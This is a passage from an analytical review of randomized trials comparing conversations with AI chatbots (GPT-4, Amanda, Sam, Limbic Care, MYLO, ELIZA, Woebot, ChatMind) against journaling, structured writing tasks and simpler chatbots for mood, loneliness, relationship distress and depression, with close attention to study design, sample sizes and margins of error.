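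## AI conversation against writing alone

A few research teams have compared talking to an AI with writing that gets no reply. People usually feel better right after talking to the AI than right after writing. But when researchers measured loneliness, relationship problems, anxiety or depression two or more weeks later, the AI had no clear advantage. The amount of writing varied widely between trials, and the models tested are now out of date.

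### Five minutes of chat and one minute of writing

In the study by Heffner and colleagues, American adults responded to topics ranging from gratitude to guilt and hurt feelings. The 193 people in the journaling group wrote about each topic for about a minute and then rated their happiness from 0 to 100. The 334 people in the chatbot group started the same way, but GPT-4 replied, and they rated their happiness after about five minutes of conversation. The journaling group wrote about every topic, while each person in the chatbot group discussed three chosen at random.

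The researchers instructed GPT-4 to be empathic and to get people to explore their emotions more deeply, so its replies probably contained more questions and sympathy than advice.

People were happier after chatting with the chatbot than after journaling for nine of the 12 topics that both groups covered, and the difference was largest for the most unpleasant topics. The researchers ranked the topics from 1 (gratitude, after which the journaling group was happiest) to 12 (hurt feelings). In a statistical model that adjusts for gender, age, education and depression, the chatbot's advantage in points is −2.09 + 1.69 × rank, or −0.4 for gratitude and 18.2 for hurt feelings. On a scale where 50 is neutral, a woman of average age, education and depression would score about 42 after writing about hurt feelings and 60 after chatting about them.

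Heffner and colleagues attribute the difference to the chatbot's replies. People who know an AI will answer might also approach the task differently from the start. To test this other explanation, the researchers compared the first message in each conversation with the journal entries. Excluding common words such as "a" and "the", first messages averaged 13.2 words and journal entries 12.1. Neither length nor emotional tone differed significantly on any topic.

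The chatbot group had already written about as much as the journaling group before GPT-4 replied, which is good evidence that people began the task in much the same way. The chatbot group then kept writing, in conversations that averaged almost four exchanges. The study therefore compares a short piece of writing with a similar piece followed by replies, more writing and four more minutes.

The researchers roughly matched the total time, because 12 one-minute entries take about as long as three five-minute conversations. However, people rated their happiness after every topic, so each rating followed one minute of writing in the journaling group and five minutes of chat in the chatbot group.

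The difference in time matters most for unpleasant topics. Writing about painful events tends to make people feel worse at first, so someone who has spent one minute recalling a deep hurt may be at their lowest point. The chatbot group had longer to recover from the memory and make sense of it. If another group had written alone for five minutes, the researchers could have seen how much of the 18 points came from the extra time and writing.

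Another problem is that the researchers describe assigning topics at random, but not assigning people at random to chat or journal. They recruited the two groups separately and gave them different questionnaires at the start. The journaling group was 62% women, with an average age of 37. The chatbot group was 43% women, with an average age of 45.

The analysis also excluded 48 of the 382 people who started in the chatbot group, but only seven of the 200 in the journaling group. Some of the 48 had not finished all three conversations. Technical faults may explain many of these cases, but if people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to give up, excluding them made the chatbot look better.

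Adjusting for age, gender, education and depression accounts only for differences the researchers recorded. They also measured depression after the chatting or writing, so either activity could have influenced the depression scores. This is probably a minor problem, since the questionnaire covers the previous two weeks.

Still, pre-existing differences between the groups don't easily explain why the gap in happiness grew as the topics became more unpleasant. If the chatbot group had contained happier people, they should have been happier after every topic, including gratitude. So the chatbot conversations probably did leave people happier than one minute of writing about something unpleasant. It is unclear how much of this effect came from the chatbot's replies.

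Another analysis in the study suggests that the replies may have worked partly by changing what people wrote. GPT-4 scored the tone of each message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The researchers predicted happiness from how far a person's first message was from neutral (5) and how far the later messages moved from the first. Someone who started at 3 and finished at 6 would score −2 for the start and +3 for the change.

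These predictions, which used only the participants' own words, reproduced about two thirds of the increase in the chatbot's advantage as topics got worse (0.93 of the 1.44 points per rank before adjustment). The researchers had fitted the model only to the chatbot conversations, but it also predicted happiness fairly well in the journaling group, with a correlation of 0.47.

The chatbot may have made people happier by leading them to write more positively about bad experiences. If so, a good set of written questions might have some of the same effect. But as with the study's other findings on tone, people may have felt better before they began writing more positively.

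### Ten minutes of each

Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *AI as your ally*, avoided both main problems with that comparison. In their study, 150 university students in Singapore vented about an irritating experience twice, a week apart, once by typing to My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, and once by typing into a Word document. Dolan (2024), in *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests*, reports that each session lasted ten minutes and that the order was random.

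Every student both talked to the chatbot and wrote alone, so the researchers could compare each student's responses to the two. Students reported less anger, frustration and fear after the chatbot than after writing. But SMU's *When No One's Around to Listen* reports no significant difference in sadness or stress, and the chatbot did not make students feel less lonely or better supported.

This result makes it less likely that extra time explains all of the advantage Heffner and colleagues found. Extra writing is not a good explanation either, since students spent part of their ten minutes with the chatbot reading its replies, so they probably wrote less than in the Word document.

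Hu and colleagues measured feelings only after each session. If the students were less angry after the chatbot than after writing alone, either the chatbot calmed them or ten minutes of uninterrupted writing about an irritation kept them angry. In the second case, a chatbot could help just by interrupting, whatever its replies contained. The students also knew when they were talking to an AI, and the researchers had told them to treat it like texting a friend, which could also have affected how they felt.

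A smaller trial at the same university had a different result. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 52 students spent five evenings chatting to ChatGPT as a friend and five evenings writing a journal, in random order. They could choose any topic. Their self-esteem was higher after the week of journaling.

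This is weak evidence that journaling is better for self-esteem. Self-esteem was one of ten exploratory measures of well-being, and when researchers test that many, one may well differ by chance. The researchers also had no measurements from before the trial, and their analysis did not include 34 of the 86 students they recruited.

*AI-driven mental health therapy*, an experiment with three groups, found that AI-guided and human-guided therapy both improved emotional clarity more than journaling did. But therapy involves much more than a reply to what someone has written, so we learn less from it about the value of replies than from the comparisons with equal time and a similar task.

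### Amanda and a structured writing task

Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) ran the trial closest to the New Year quarrel example, reported in *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*. They recruited people, mostly in Britain, who had a specific problem with their partner, and randomly assigned them either to talk to Amanda, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, or to do a writing task.

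Amanda was instructed to act as a relationship therapist. It had to reflect back what the person said, offer empathy and ask one question at a time. It could not give advice until at least ten interactions had passed, and it had to save its suggestions for the end. The conversations were meant to last 20 to 30 minutes and averaged 27 interactions.

The writing task guided people through four steps. It came from a 2013 experiment by Finkel and colleagues, who found that it helped preserve the quality of marriages. People first wrote a factual account of a recent disagreement, then described how a neutral third party who wanted the best for everyone might see it. Next they wrote about what makes it hard to take that view during an argument, and finally about how they could manage to do so over the following two weeks. Each step took three to five minutes, so the whole task took 12 to 20 minutes.

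The final sample had 130 people in the Amanda group and 128 in the writing group. The researchers measured 14 outcomes before the session, immediately after it and two weeks later. Thirteen improved over time, and almost none differed by group. The table shows five of the 14.

| Average score | Amanda: before → after → two weeks | Writing: before → after → two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Distress about the problem (lower is better) | 3.92 → 3.57 → 3.20 | 3.50 → 3.37 → 2.82 |
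| Severity of the problem (lower is better) | 4.29 → 3.84 → 3.56 | 3.97 → 3.61 → 3.40 |
| Communication about the problem (higher is better) | 4.63 → 5.09 → 5.30 | 4.62 → 5.09 → 5.33 |
| Relationship satisfaction (higher is better) | 15.89 → 16.30 → 16.46 | 16.58 → 16.75 → 16.95 |
| Well-being (higher is better) | 4.08 → 4.11 → 4.30 | 4.14 → 4.15 → 4.32 |

The writing group was less distressed about its problems overall, but this was already true before the session, so it is not a benefit of writing. The groups' changes differed significantly on only one outcome, a pattern of arguing in which the partner presses for a discussion and the participant withdraws. The Amanda group reported less of this immediately after the session, but the difference was no longer significant two weeks later. With 14 outcomes, one such result could easily be due to chance.

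Judging by the averages, the chatbot may have had a short-lived advantage. Immediately after the session, the Amanda group had improved more than the writing group on 13 of the 14 outcomes, though never by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. Two weeks later, it was ahead on only eight, and no difference in either direction was larger than about 0.15 standard deviations.

This is only a hint because the outcomes overlap. A group that felt a bit more hopeful for any reason would probably do better on many of them at once. The Amanda group also started with slightly worse scores on most outcomes, which left it more room to improve.

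### What "comparably effective" can mean

The trial by Vowels and colleagues does not quite establish that either the chatbot or the writing task was effective, or that the two were comparable, though they conclude that the two were "comparably effective".

The study had no untreated group, so we can't tell how much people would have improved anyway. In the breakup trial, the group that only filled out questionnaires also improved. Earlier research on the writing task gives some reason to think the task helped, but that research involved different people.

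The trial may have been too small to show whether the two were comparable. With about 120 people per group at the two-week follow-up, it could reliably detect only a difference (d) of about 0.36 or more. The usual effect of expressive writing is about 0.15. If Amanda's replies had added that much again, the trial would probably have missed it.

The researchers based their power calculation on an effect that explains 10% of the variation in the outcome. They believed this gave them enough people to detect a small effect, but by the cut-offs they use elsewhere in the paper, a small effect explains 1% and a medium one 6%.

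To show that a chatbot is no worse than writing, researchers have to choose a non-inferiority margin before the trial, which is the largest disadvantage that still counts as no worse. The chatbot passes if the confidence interval rules out any larger disadvantage. With 120 people per group, the interval extends about 0.25 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. If the estimated difference were zero, the chatbot would pass with a margin of 0.3 but not 0.2. Vowels and colleagues did not set a margin because they had expected the chatbot to do better.

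The trial of the chatbot Amanda used a per-protocol analysis, which includes only people who did what the trial asked of them. It excluded 61 of the 319 people who started, some because they had stopped talking to Amanda or could not get it to work. The people who remained in the Amanda group may therefore have been unusually patient or well disposed to chatbots. An analysis of everyone assigned to each group would have been a fairer test of what happens when a service offers people a chatbot.

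Amanda's users rated its replies an average of 4.35 out of 5 for helpfulness and 4.46 for being supportive, but people who got no replies improved about as much. A developer therefore couldn't tell from the ratings alone how much good the replies had done. Zech and Rimé found a similar gap between ratings and improvement with human listeners.

We also don't know whether people found Amanda more helpful than writing. The writing group rated its task on similar questions, but the researchers did not publish those ratings, explaining that they included the questions only to make the two conditions more equal.

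The benefit may not have come from articulation alone. The writing group received no replies, but its four well-chosen instructions were a form of expert guidance. One asked people to reframe the quarrel, and reframing was what helped most in the experiments with human listeners. Amanda mostly asked questions, and its users gave it only 3.64 out of 5 for offering new insights or perspectives. The trial therefore compared tailored questions and some late advice with a fixed set of good questions, and it found no clear sign that the tailoring and advice made a difference.

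### Two weeks with a chatbot, a stranger or a journal

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, studied 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, some texted another first-year student, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote a journal entry each day. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, students were assigned to these groups at random, and the journal entry was a single sentence. The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in.

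404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted another person, compared with around 2% in both the chatbot and journaling groups.

The chatbot group wrote far more than the journaling group. Its members exchanged eight to ten messages a day with Sam, or more than 100 over the two weeks, while the journaling group wrote 14 sentences. If the chatbot had done better, the extra writing could have been the reason. But it did no better than journaling on loneliness, even though its users had both the replies and the extra writing.

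UBC reports that students' day-to-day mood was less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling. But in this trial, the chatbot did no better than journaling on loneliness after two weeks.

The trial does not rule out an effect of replies on loneliness, because with roughly 100 students per group it could have missed a small benefit. As Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, most of the students were also not very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement.

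The success of the human pairs probably had little to do with better replies, because Sam expressed more empathy than the students did. The researchers suspect that people also need to give support, and students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Unlike a chatbot, a fellow student can also become an actual friend. The human pairs had met briefly in person before they started texting, and a third of them exchanged contact details.

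### Apps against workbooks

Some researchers have compared AI with workbooks, which do not respond to what people write. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores to an app called Limbic Care or a digital workbook. Both taught the same CBT course over six weeks. The workbook used text and pictures with blank boxes for answers, while the app taught through conversation. App users could also chat freely about their feelings or have guided sessions in which the AI recommended exercises.

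The researchers paid people to complete weekly surveys but not to use the app or workbook. Unlike most of the others, this trial therefore measures whether people keep using the materials voluntarily. App users opened their materials 2.4 times as often as workbook users and spent 3.8 times as long on them.

Yet anxiety and depression did not differ between the groups overall. The trial was about twice as large as the one with Amanda and could reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations, so the extra use is unlikely to have had a large benefit.

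One explanation is that the extra time with the app did little good. Another is that most of the improvement in both groups was regression to the mean, since people needed raised scores to take part. A third is that the workbook worked well in small amounts. The trial can't distinguish these explanations without an untreated group.

Anxiety fell more among people who chose guided sessions. This might mean personalised guidance helps, but those people may simply have been more motivated. The researchers describe the finding as exploratory.

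The workbook was an imperfect control for writing alone, because people could read it without writing anything and the researchers could not track which pages they viewed. The comparison therefore shows what conversation added to a course of information and exercises, rather than what the AI's replies add to writing.

The researchers, some of whom work for the company that makes the app, planned the trial to test non-inferiority but then analysed it as a test of whether the app was better. In *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, a summary on the company's website, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2024) nevertheless described the app as "as safe and effective as digital workbooks". Finding no significant advantage for either side is not enough to show that the two are equally safe and effective.

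*Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* followed 244 people having group CBT as part of ordinary care in Britain's National Health Service. The 150 who used an AI tool for their exercises attended more sessions and dropped out less often than the 94 who used standard workbooks. The study did not assign people at random, so the more committed patients may have been more likely to use the tool.

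### Why the results differ

The trials disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they measured different things at different times.

| Trial | AI condition | Writing condition | When measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heffner and colleagues | 5 minutes per topic | 1 minute per topic | Immediately | Happier after AI |
| Hu and colleagues | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | Immediately | Less anger, frustration and fear after AI; no clear difference in sadness, stress or loneliness |
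| Vowels and colleagues | 20–30 minutes | 12–20 minutes, structured | Immediately and after two weeks | Almost no clear differences |
| Li | 8–10 messages a day | One sentence a day | Daily and after two weeks | Better mood after AI; no difference in loneliness |
| McFadyen and colleagues | App, used as much as people liked | Workbook, used as much as people liked | Weekly for six weeks | No overall difference in anxiety or depression |

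The clearest pattern is that AI conversation did better on passing moods, such as anger or momentary happiness, than on lasting conditions, such as loneliness or depression. This could be because replies soothe people for a while without changing their situation. In Nils and Rimé's experiment, the benefits of a friend's sympathy were similarly brief.

But timing and outcome are confounded in most of these trials. The researchers who asked about momentary feelings did so immediately, and those who waited for weeks mostly asked about more stable problems. A conversation could have a lasting effect on mood that nobody measured. It could also have no effect on loneliness at any point, and Hu and colleagues found none immediately after their sessions.

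The trial with Amanda is a better test of timing because it used the same 14 questionnaire measures immediately after the session and two weeks later. Amanda's small advantage after the session had mostly disappeared by the second measurement. This is consistent with a short-lived benefit, but the differences were too small and uncertain to be conclusive.

The strength of the writing task probably matters too. The chatbot had its biggest advantage when the comparison was one minute of unguided writing about something painful. It had hardly any advantage over more structured tasks, such as the reappraisal exercise and the CBT workbook. If good instructions make writing more useful, a chatbot has less to add. In reviews of expressive writing, more directive instructions went with larger effects, which would fit this explanation.

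The difference in structure between talking to a chatbot and writing alone cannot explain all the results. In the trial with the chatbot Sam, the writing task was as weak as it could be, and the chatbot still did not reduce loneliness more than writing did. Differences in time spent can't explain them all either, because students in Singapore were less angry after ten minutes with a chatbot than after ten minutes of writing.

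Whether talking to a chatbot helps more than writing alone therefore depends on the user's goal. Someone who wants to calm down this evening after a quarrel would probably do better to talk to a chatbot than to write a few lines about it. If the goal is to improve the relationship over the next two weeks, 20 minutes of guided writing might work as well as talking to a chatbot.

Results may differ with other control conditions. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for a review of the controls researchers use in this field.

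### The age of the models

All these trials tested models well behind today's. Heffner and colleagues collected their data with GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024. The trial with Amanda used GPT-4o in July 2024, and Ho and colleagues used the same model in the spring of 2025. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model. The workbook trial tested Limbic Care as it was in June and July 2024, and Dolan's article on the Snapchat trial appeared in November 2024.

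Current models are much stronger, but this doesn't necessarily make every part of a conversation more helpful. Two researchers rated the empathy in Amanda's transcripts on a scale from 0 to 3, and every conversation got a 3. Sam was already more empathic than human students. If only expressions of sympathy mattered, newer models would have little room to improve.

The content of the replies had more room for improvement. Amanda's users found it somewhat repetitive (3.15 out of 5) and rated it only middling for new insights. A stronger model might notice that the woman's partner felt outnumbered, where GPT-4o would only have asked her how the quarrel made her feel. If better interpretations help people for longer than sympathy does, the content of a model's replies could now have a considerably larger effect than it did in these trials.

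The content effect could also be much the same with current models. A stronger model can ask better questions as well as give better advice, so a larger benefit over writing might come from the questions. People may also already know most of what a model could tell them about their own relationships. None of these trials tested a current model against writing, so the content effect today is unmeasured.

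## AI conversation against simpler chatbots

When a chatbot helps people more than writing alone does, the reason may simply be that they get a reply. Researchers can test this by giving the comparison group a simpler chatbot. Both groups then type about a problem, read a reply and type again, so any difference between them should come mainly from the quality of the replies. In the trials so far, people usually rated the more sophisticated chatbot as more helpful, but their symptoms did not clearly improve more. Most of the trials were too small to rule out a worthwhile difference.

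However, a simpler chatbot can have effects of its own. If the woman who quarrelled about New Year types three paragraphs about her partner's family and ELIZA replies "Tell me more about your family", she may feel worse than if she had received no reply. A better chatbot could then score higher just by not annoying her. Two chatbots can also differ in both their questions and their advice, in which case a trial measures the combined effect of both differences.

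### Three trials of MYLO and ELIZA

Researchers in Britain have three times compared ELIZA with Manage Your Life Online (MYLO), a chatbot that Warren Mansell developed at the University of Manchester. MYLO imitates the method of levels, a therapy that uses open questions to help people notice how they are thinking about a problem. *A Rule-Based Conversational Agent for Mental Health and Well-Being in Young People* explains that MYLO looks for key terms in what the user types, then picks a question based on those terms and on how users have rated that pairing of terms and question before. When one user wrote about feeling helpless over a mother's illness, MYLO asked why this was important.

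Like ELIZA, MYLO gives almost no information or advice. These trials therefore compare better questions with cruder ones, and they test how well a chatbot draws out the user's own thoughts more than the content it provides.

The first trial, *Manage Your Life Online (MYLO)* (Gaffney, Mansell and colleagues, 2013), randomly assigned 48 students to discuss a current problem with one of the two programs. Distress, depression, anxiety and stress fell in both groups. Students found MYLO more helpful and felt it had done more to resolve their problem. Those who expected more from computer-based help also tended to rate MYLO as more helpful, so their expectations may have influenced the ratings.

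The second trial, reported in *Manage Your Life Online* (Bird, Mansell and colleagues, 2018), was a larger online version. Of the 213 people who completed the first questionnaire, only 171 used a program and answered questions straight afterwards. The researchers could not tell which program, if any, the other 42 had received, so they could not check whether more people gave up on one program than on the other. Only 67 people answered again two weeks later.

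The third trial, by Bennion and colleagues, recruited 112 people aged 51 to 90 through the University of the Third Age, a movement that offers learning to retired people. All the participants had a problem that was upsetting them but no diagnosed mental disorder. The researchers gave ELIZA the same screen layout as MYLO so that people would judge the conversation rather than the program's appearance. They analysed data from the 94 people who completed every stage.

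Both of the larger trials asked people to rate their distress about the problem from 0 to 10.

| Trial and program | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and colleagues, MYLO (85 people) | 6.42 | 5.12 | 4.29 |
| Bird and colleagues, ELIZA (86 people) | 6.34 | 5.47 | 4.78 |
| Bennion and colleagues, MYLO (47 people) | 6.17 | 3.68 | 3.21 |
| Bennion and colleagues, ELIZA (47 people) | 6.02 | 4.45 | 4.23 |

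The two-week figures for Bird's trial include people who did not return, on the assumption that their scores had not changed. Among those who returned, the averages were 3.07 with MYLO and 3.82 with ELIZA.

Bird and colleagues found no significant difference between MYLO and ELIZA users in distress or symptoms. Right after the session, MYLO users felt that their problem was closer to being resolved, but ELIZA users made more progress over the next two weeks.

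In the trial with older adults, distress fell by 2.96 points with MYLO and 1.79 with ELIZA. The difference between the groups was not significant just after the chat and was barely significant two weeks later (p = .05). The later difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, but could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.8. On a questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress, ELIZA users improved slightly more than MYLO users, by 11.3 points compared with 10.9.

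Across the three trials, MYLO may have reduced distress slightly more than the simpler chatbot. Its advantage just after the session was about 0.3 standard deviations in the first trial, 0.2 in the second and 0.4 in the third. The average, weighted by sample size, is roughly 0.25, with a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.5. A trial would need about 250 people per group to detect an effect of that size reliably, and all three had fewer than 90 per group. MYLO showed no similar advantage on the symptom questionnaires, so a chatbot that asks better questions may ease distress about a particular problem without affecting general mood.

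### Less distress but low ratings

Just after the chat, the older adults gave both programs low ratings for helpfulness, 2.94 out of 10 for MYLO and 1.43 for ELIZA. Yet their distress had fallen by then, by 40% with MYLO and 26% with ELIZA.

People may have based their helpfulness ratings on whether the program had solved their problem, which it mostly had not. They rated how fully their problem was resolved at only 2.17 out of 10 after MYLO and 1.51 after ELIZA. MYLO users who reported more resolution also tended to rate the program as much more helpful (a correlation of 0.78). A problem can become less upsetting without being resolved.

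Users may also have credited themselves for the improvement. Someone who realises while typing to ELIZA that her partner's tone hurt her most could fairly say that the program was no help. If so, we would expect low ratings alongside a large fall in distress when most of the benefit comes from putting the problem into words. But we would expect the same if neither the program nor the writing helped and people were recovering anyway.

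Ratings also partly reflect how pleasant a program is to use. People who found MYLO easier to use tended to rate it as more helpful (correlation 0.55), but the link was weaker for ELIZA (0.34).

The relationship chatbot Amanda showed the opposite mismatch, as people rated it highly but it had little or no advantage over a writing task. Helpfulness ratings can therefore greatly overstate or understate what a chatbot contributed. In all three trials comparing MYLO with ELIZA, people rated MYLO as more helpful, but no trial found a difference in depression, anxiety or stress.

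### No untreated group, and nine more minutes

None of the three trials had an untreated group, so we can't tell how much people would have improved without a chatbot. Bird and colleagues argue that regression to the mean is less likely to explain the immediate improvement, because people used the programs for only about ten minutes on average. This is reasonable, since most problems don't fade in ten minutes, but describing the problem could have caused the improvement regardless of what the program asked.

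Some of the improvement may not have been real. Bennion and colleagues measured depression, anxiety and stress with a questionnaire that asks about the past week. People had 24 hours to start their chat after receiving the link, so their first two sets of answers covered almost the same week. Yet the average total fell from 27.1 to 20.0 with MYLO and from 28.5 to 20.6 with ELIZA.

A 20-minute chat can't change how people felt during the previous week. They may have remembered that week as better because they now felt better, or answered differently because they had just seen the same questions. An untreated group that filled in the questionnaire twice would have shown how much scores fall from repeating the questions alone.

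MYLO users also chatted for longer. The older adults averaged 24 minutes with MYLO and 15 with ELIZA. In Bird's trial the averages were 13 and 5 minutes, although the researchers had suggested at least 15.

If MYLO's questions kept people interested, the extra time they spent is part of its benefit. But the extra writing might have helped just as much if the questions had been cruder. Adjusting for session length afterwards has the same flaw as controlling for word count, so researchers would have to set the same session length for both groups and check how much each group wrote.

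### Woebot, ELIZA, a journal and a reading group

A 2023 trial by Laura Eltahawy and colleagues had almost the right groups for separating the sources of benefit. According to Mad in America, students who said they had anxiety or depression each spent two weeks with either Woebot (a chatbot with daily check-ins and CBT exercises), ELIZA, a journaling app called Daylio, or educational reading about depression. The students improved on average, and the researchers found no differences between the groups in depression, anxiety, or positive and negative feelings.

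The researchers recruited 120 students for the trial but could analyse only 65, with 18 in the Woebot group, 18 in the ELIZA group, 15 in the Daylio group and 14 in the reading group. A comparison of two groups of 18 can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.95 standard deviations or more. Psychological treatments rarely differ from one another by that much, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial advantage for Woebot or the journal.

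In a second analysis of each group separately, ELIZA users improved significantly on all four measures, Daylio users on two, Woebot users on one and the reading group on none. The direct comparison found no difference, and in groups this small, two nearly identical improvements can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance, so these results do not show that ELIZA worked better than Woebot.

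Eltahawy and colleagues conclude that companies should stop using trials with untreated control groups to market chatbots as equivalent to psychotherapy. The argument is sound, although their own trial is weak evidence.

ELIZA, MYLO and the version of Woebot tested in these trials were all rule-based, unlike today's leading chatbots, so the results can't show how much a current model's advice helps. They can still suggest how much people improve while using a program that contributes very little.

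### A therapy chatbot and ordinary ChatGPT

Newer trials have compared generative chatbots with other chatbots. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta (2026) studied 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. For three weeks, 44 used ChatMind, a generative chatbot built around solution-focused therapy, which asks about a person's problem and hopes and then helps them find a small step forward. Another 60 used ordinary ChatGPT, and 43 only filled in questionnaires.

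Kuta asked both chatbot groups to have three conversations a week, and asked the ChatGPT group to talk about whatever was bothering them, as if to an AI therapist.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers favour the first group named in each column.

| Outcome | Therapy chatbot against questionnaires only | ChatGPT against questionnaires only | Therapy chatbot against ChatGPT (95% interval) |
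|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.03 (−0.39 to 0.46) |
| Severity and impairment from depression | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.13 (−0.25 to 0.51) |
| Anxiety | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.11 (−0.32 to 0.54) |
| Well-being | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.29) |

Only the two effects of about 0.45 on depressive symptoms were statistically significant. The two chatbots appeared almost equally effective on that measure, but the interval for the difference between them is wide enough that either could be better than the other by about as much as both were better than questionnaires. Kuta had planned the trial as a pilot and calculated that 16 people per group would be enough to detect an effect only if it was very large (1.24).

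The comparison with ChatGPT tests whether a therapeutic structure adds anything to an ordinary model. Because ChatGPT also gives advice, reassurance and interpretations, even a precise estimate of no difference would not show that the replies had no effect. The comparison with questionnaires, as in the waitlist trials, combines the effect of the replies with the effects of writing and of expecting to benefit.

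The groups also differed in how much they used the chatbots. About 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all nine conversations, compared with 39% of the therapy chatbot group, who needed a promotional code to get into their app. Kuta could not track how long people spent talking to either chatbot. Many people dropped out, but the paper gives inconsistent numbers. According to the text, 92 people completed the final questionnaire, while the participant table lists only 71 who did not drop out.

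### Two versions of Woebot

In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 160 adults to use one of two versions of Woebot for two weeks. Both versions offered the same activities, such as challenging a negative thought or listing three things to be grateful for. One version followed fixed rules, and the other used OpenAI language models to interpret users' messages and write replies.

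Using two versions of one product keeps the exercises and the app's reputation the same. It also seems to have kept beliefs about which version people had similar across the groups. In the generative group, 66% correctly identified their version, compared with 34% in the rule-based group. If everyone had to choose one or the other, about two thirds of each group thought they had the generative version. Expectancy should then have been similar in both groups, which is very hard to achieve when the comparison is a blank page.

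Users confirmed that the generative version had correctly described their problem 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rule-based version. Yet satisfaction was nearly identical (23.5 and 24.0 points), and by the end both groups averaged 3.9 for their bond with the chatbot. More accurate replies apparently did not make people like the chatbot more, although the researchers had not recruited enough people to test for differences between the groups.

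The trial can't show whether more accurate replies helped people, because the researchers reported no measure of distress or symptoms. The generative version could not give medical advice or answer off-topic questions, and people spent much of their time on exercises in which they supplied the new thoughts themselves. The researchers all worked for Woebot's maker, which paid for the study.

The models in both trials are also old. Campellone and colleagues recruited people in October 2023 and used text-davinci-003, a relative of GPT-3. Kuta's ChatGPT group mostly used GPT-4o between late 2024 and early 2025.

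### What "no difference" could mean

If the benefit comes entirely from putting a problem into words, two chatbots that get people to write about their problems to the same extent should help equally, however good their replies are. A trial that finds no difference between the chatbots fits this explanation.

But if better replies add 0.25 standard deviations, a trial with 47 people per group, like the one with older adults, would show no significant difference more than three-quarters of the time. The margins of error in these trials are all larger than 0.25 standard deviations.

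| Comparison | People analysed | Approximate margin of error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| MYLO and ELIZA, Gaffney and colleagues | 48 | ±0.57 |
| MYLO and ELIZA, Bird and colleagues | 171 | ±0.30 |
| MYLO and ELIZA, Bennion and colleagues | 94 | ±0.40 |
| Woebot and ELIZA, Eltahawy and colleagues | 36 | ±0.65 |
| Therapy chatbot and ChatGPT, Kuta | 104 | ±0.43 |

The first four margins are for a simple comparison of final scores between equal groups, and the last comes from Kuta's interval for depressive symptoms.

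A larger trial would help to separate the two explanations, but it would not be enough. Two chatbots could also produce the same results because their replies help equally, or because neither helps and everyone recovers at the same rate. To distinguish these possibilities, a trial needs a group that writes without getting replies and a group that does nothing.

With about 350 people in each of four groups, the margin of error for the difference between any two groups would be about 0.15 standard deviations. If writing alone beat doing nothing by 0.3, and a simple chatbot and a current model both did about as well as writing alone, the best explanation would be that people benefited from putting their thoughts into words. The replies might still add something, but probably no more than 0.15.

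If the current model beat the simple chatbot by 0.25, its replies would have made a difference that the earlier trials were too small to detect. If the simple chatbot matched the current model and both beat writing, the benefit would probably come from being asked questions or believing that something is listening. If all four groups improved equally, the most likely explanation would be that people were getting better anyway.

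## Changing the topic or the AI's instructions

Researchers can also give everyone a capable model and randomly vary either what people write about or how the model behaves. In the largest such experiments, these changes affected people's mood and their feelings about the AI but made little or no difference to well-being weeks later.

It is hard to change only one side of a conversation. A model replies differently to someone writing about a quarrel than to someone writing about gardening, and people may confide more in a warmer model. So before attributing a result to the user's side or the model's, we need to check what else changed.

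### Personal problems and hobbies

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the British population. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Each participant first chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often felt lonely or excluded. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

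Eight of the groups discussed a personal problem. They formed a 2×2×2 factorial design, in which three parts of the model's instructions each had two versions:

- The safety instructions were either a brief reminder to keep the user safe or a long set of rules, such as giving only evidence-based advice.
- The advice instructions allowed any kind of advice or asked for specific steps that the person could take.
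- The model either had no background information about the person or had details such as their age and questionnaire answers.

The ninth group was the control. Its 256 members talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest.

About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The hobby group also had advice to follow because GPT-4o made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange in those conversations.

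The researchers measured well-being by combining 90 questionnaire items about things like mood, sleep and anxiety into a single score, on which one point is roughly one standard deviation. The table compares how much different groups' scores changed from before the conversation. Negative numbers mean the first group named did worse.

| Comparison | Just after (95% interval) | Two to three weeks later (95% interval) |
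|---|---|---|
| Problem against hobby | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Problem, with personal information, against hobby | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Followed advice against did not, problem groups | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
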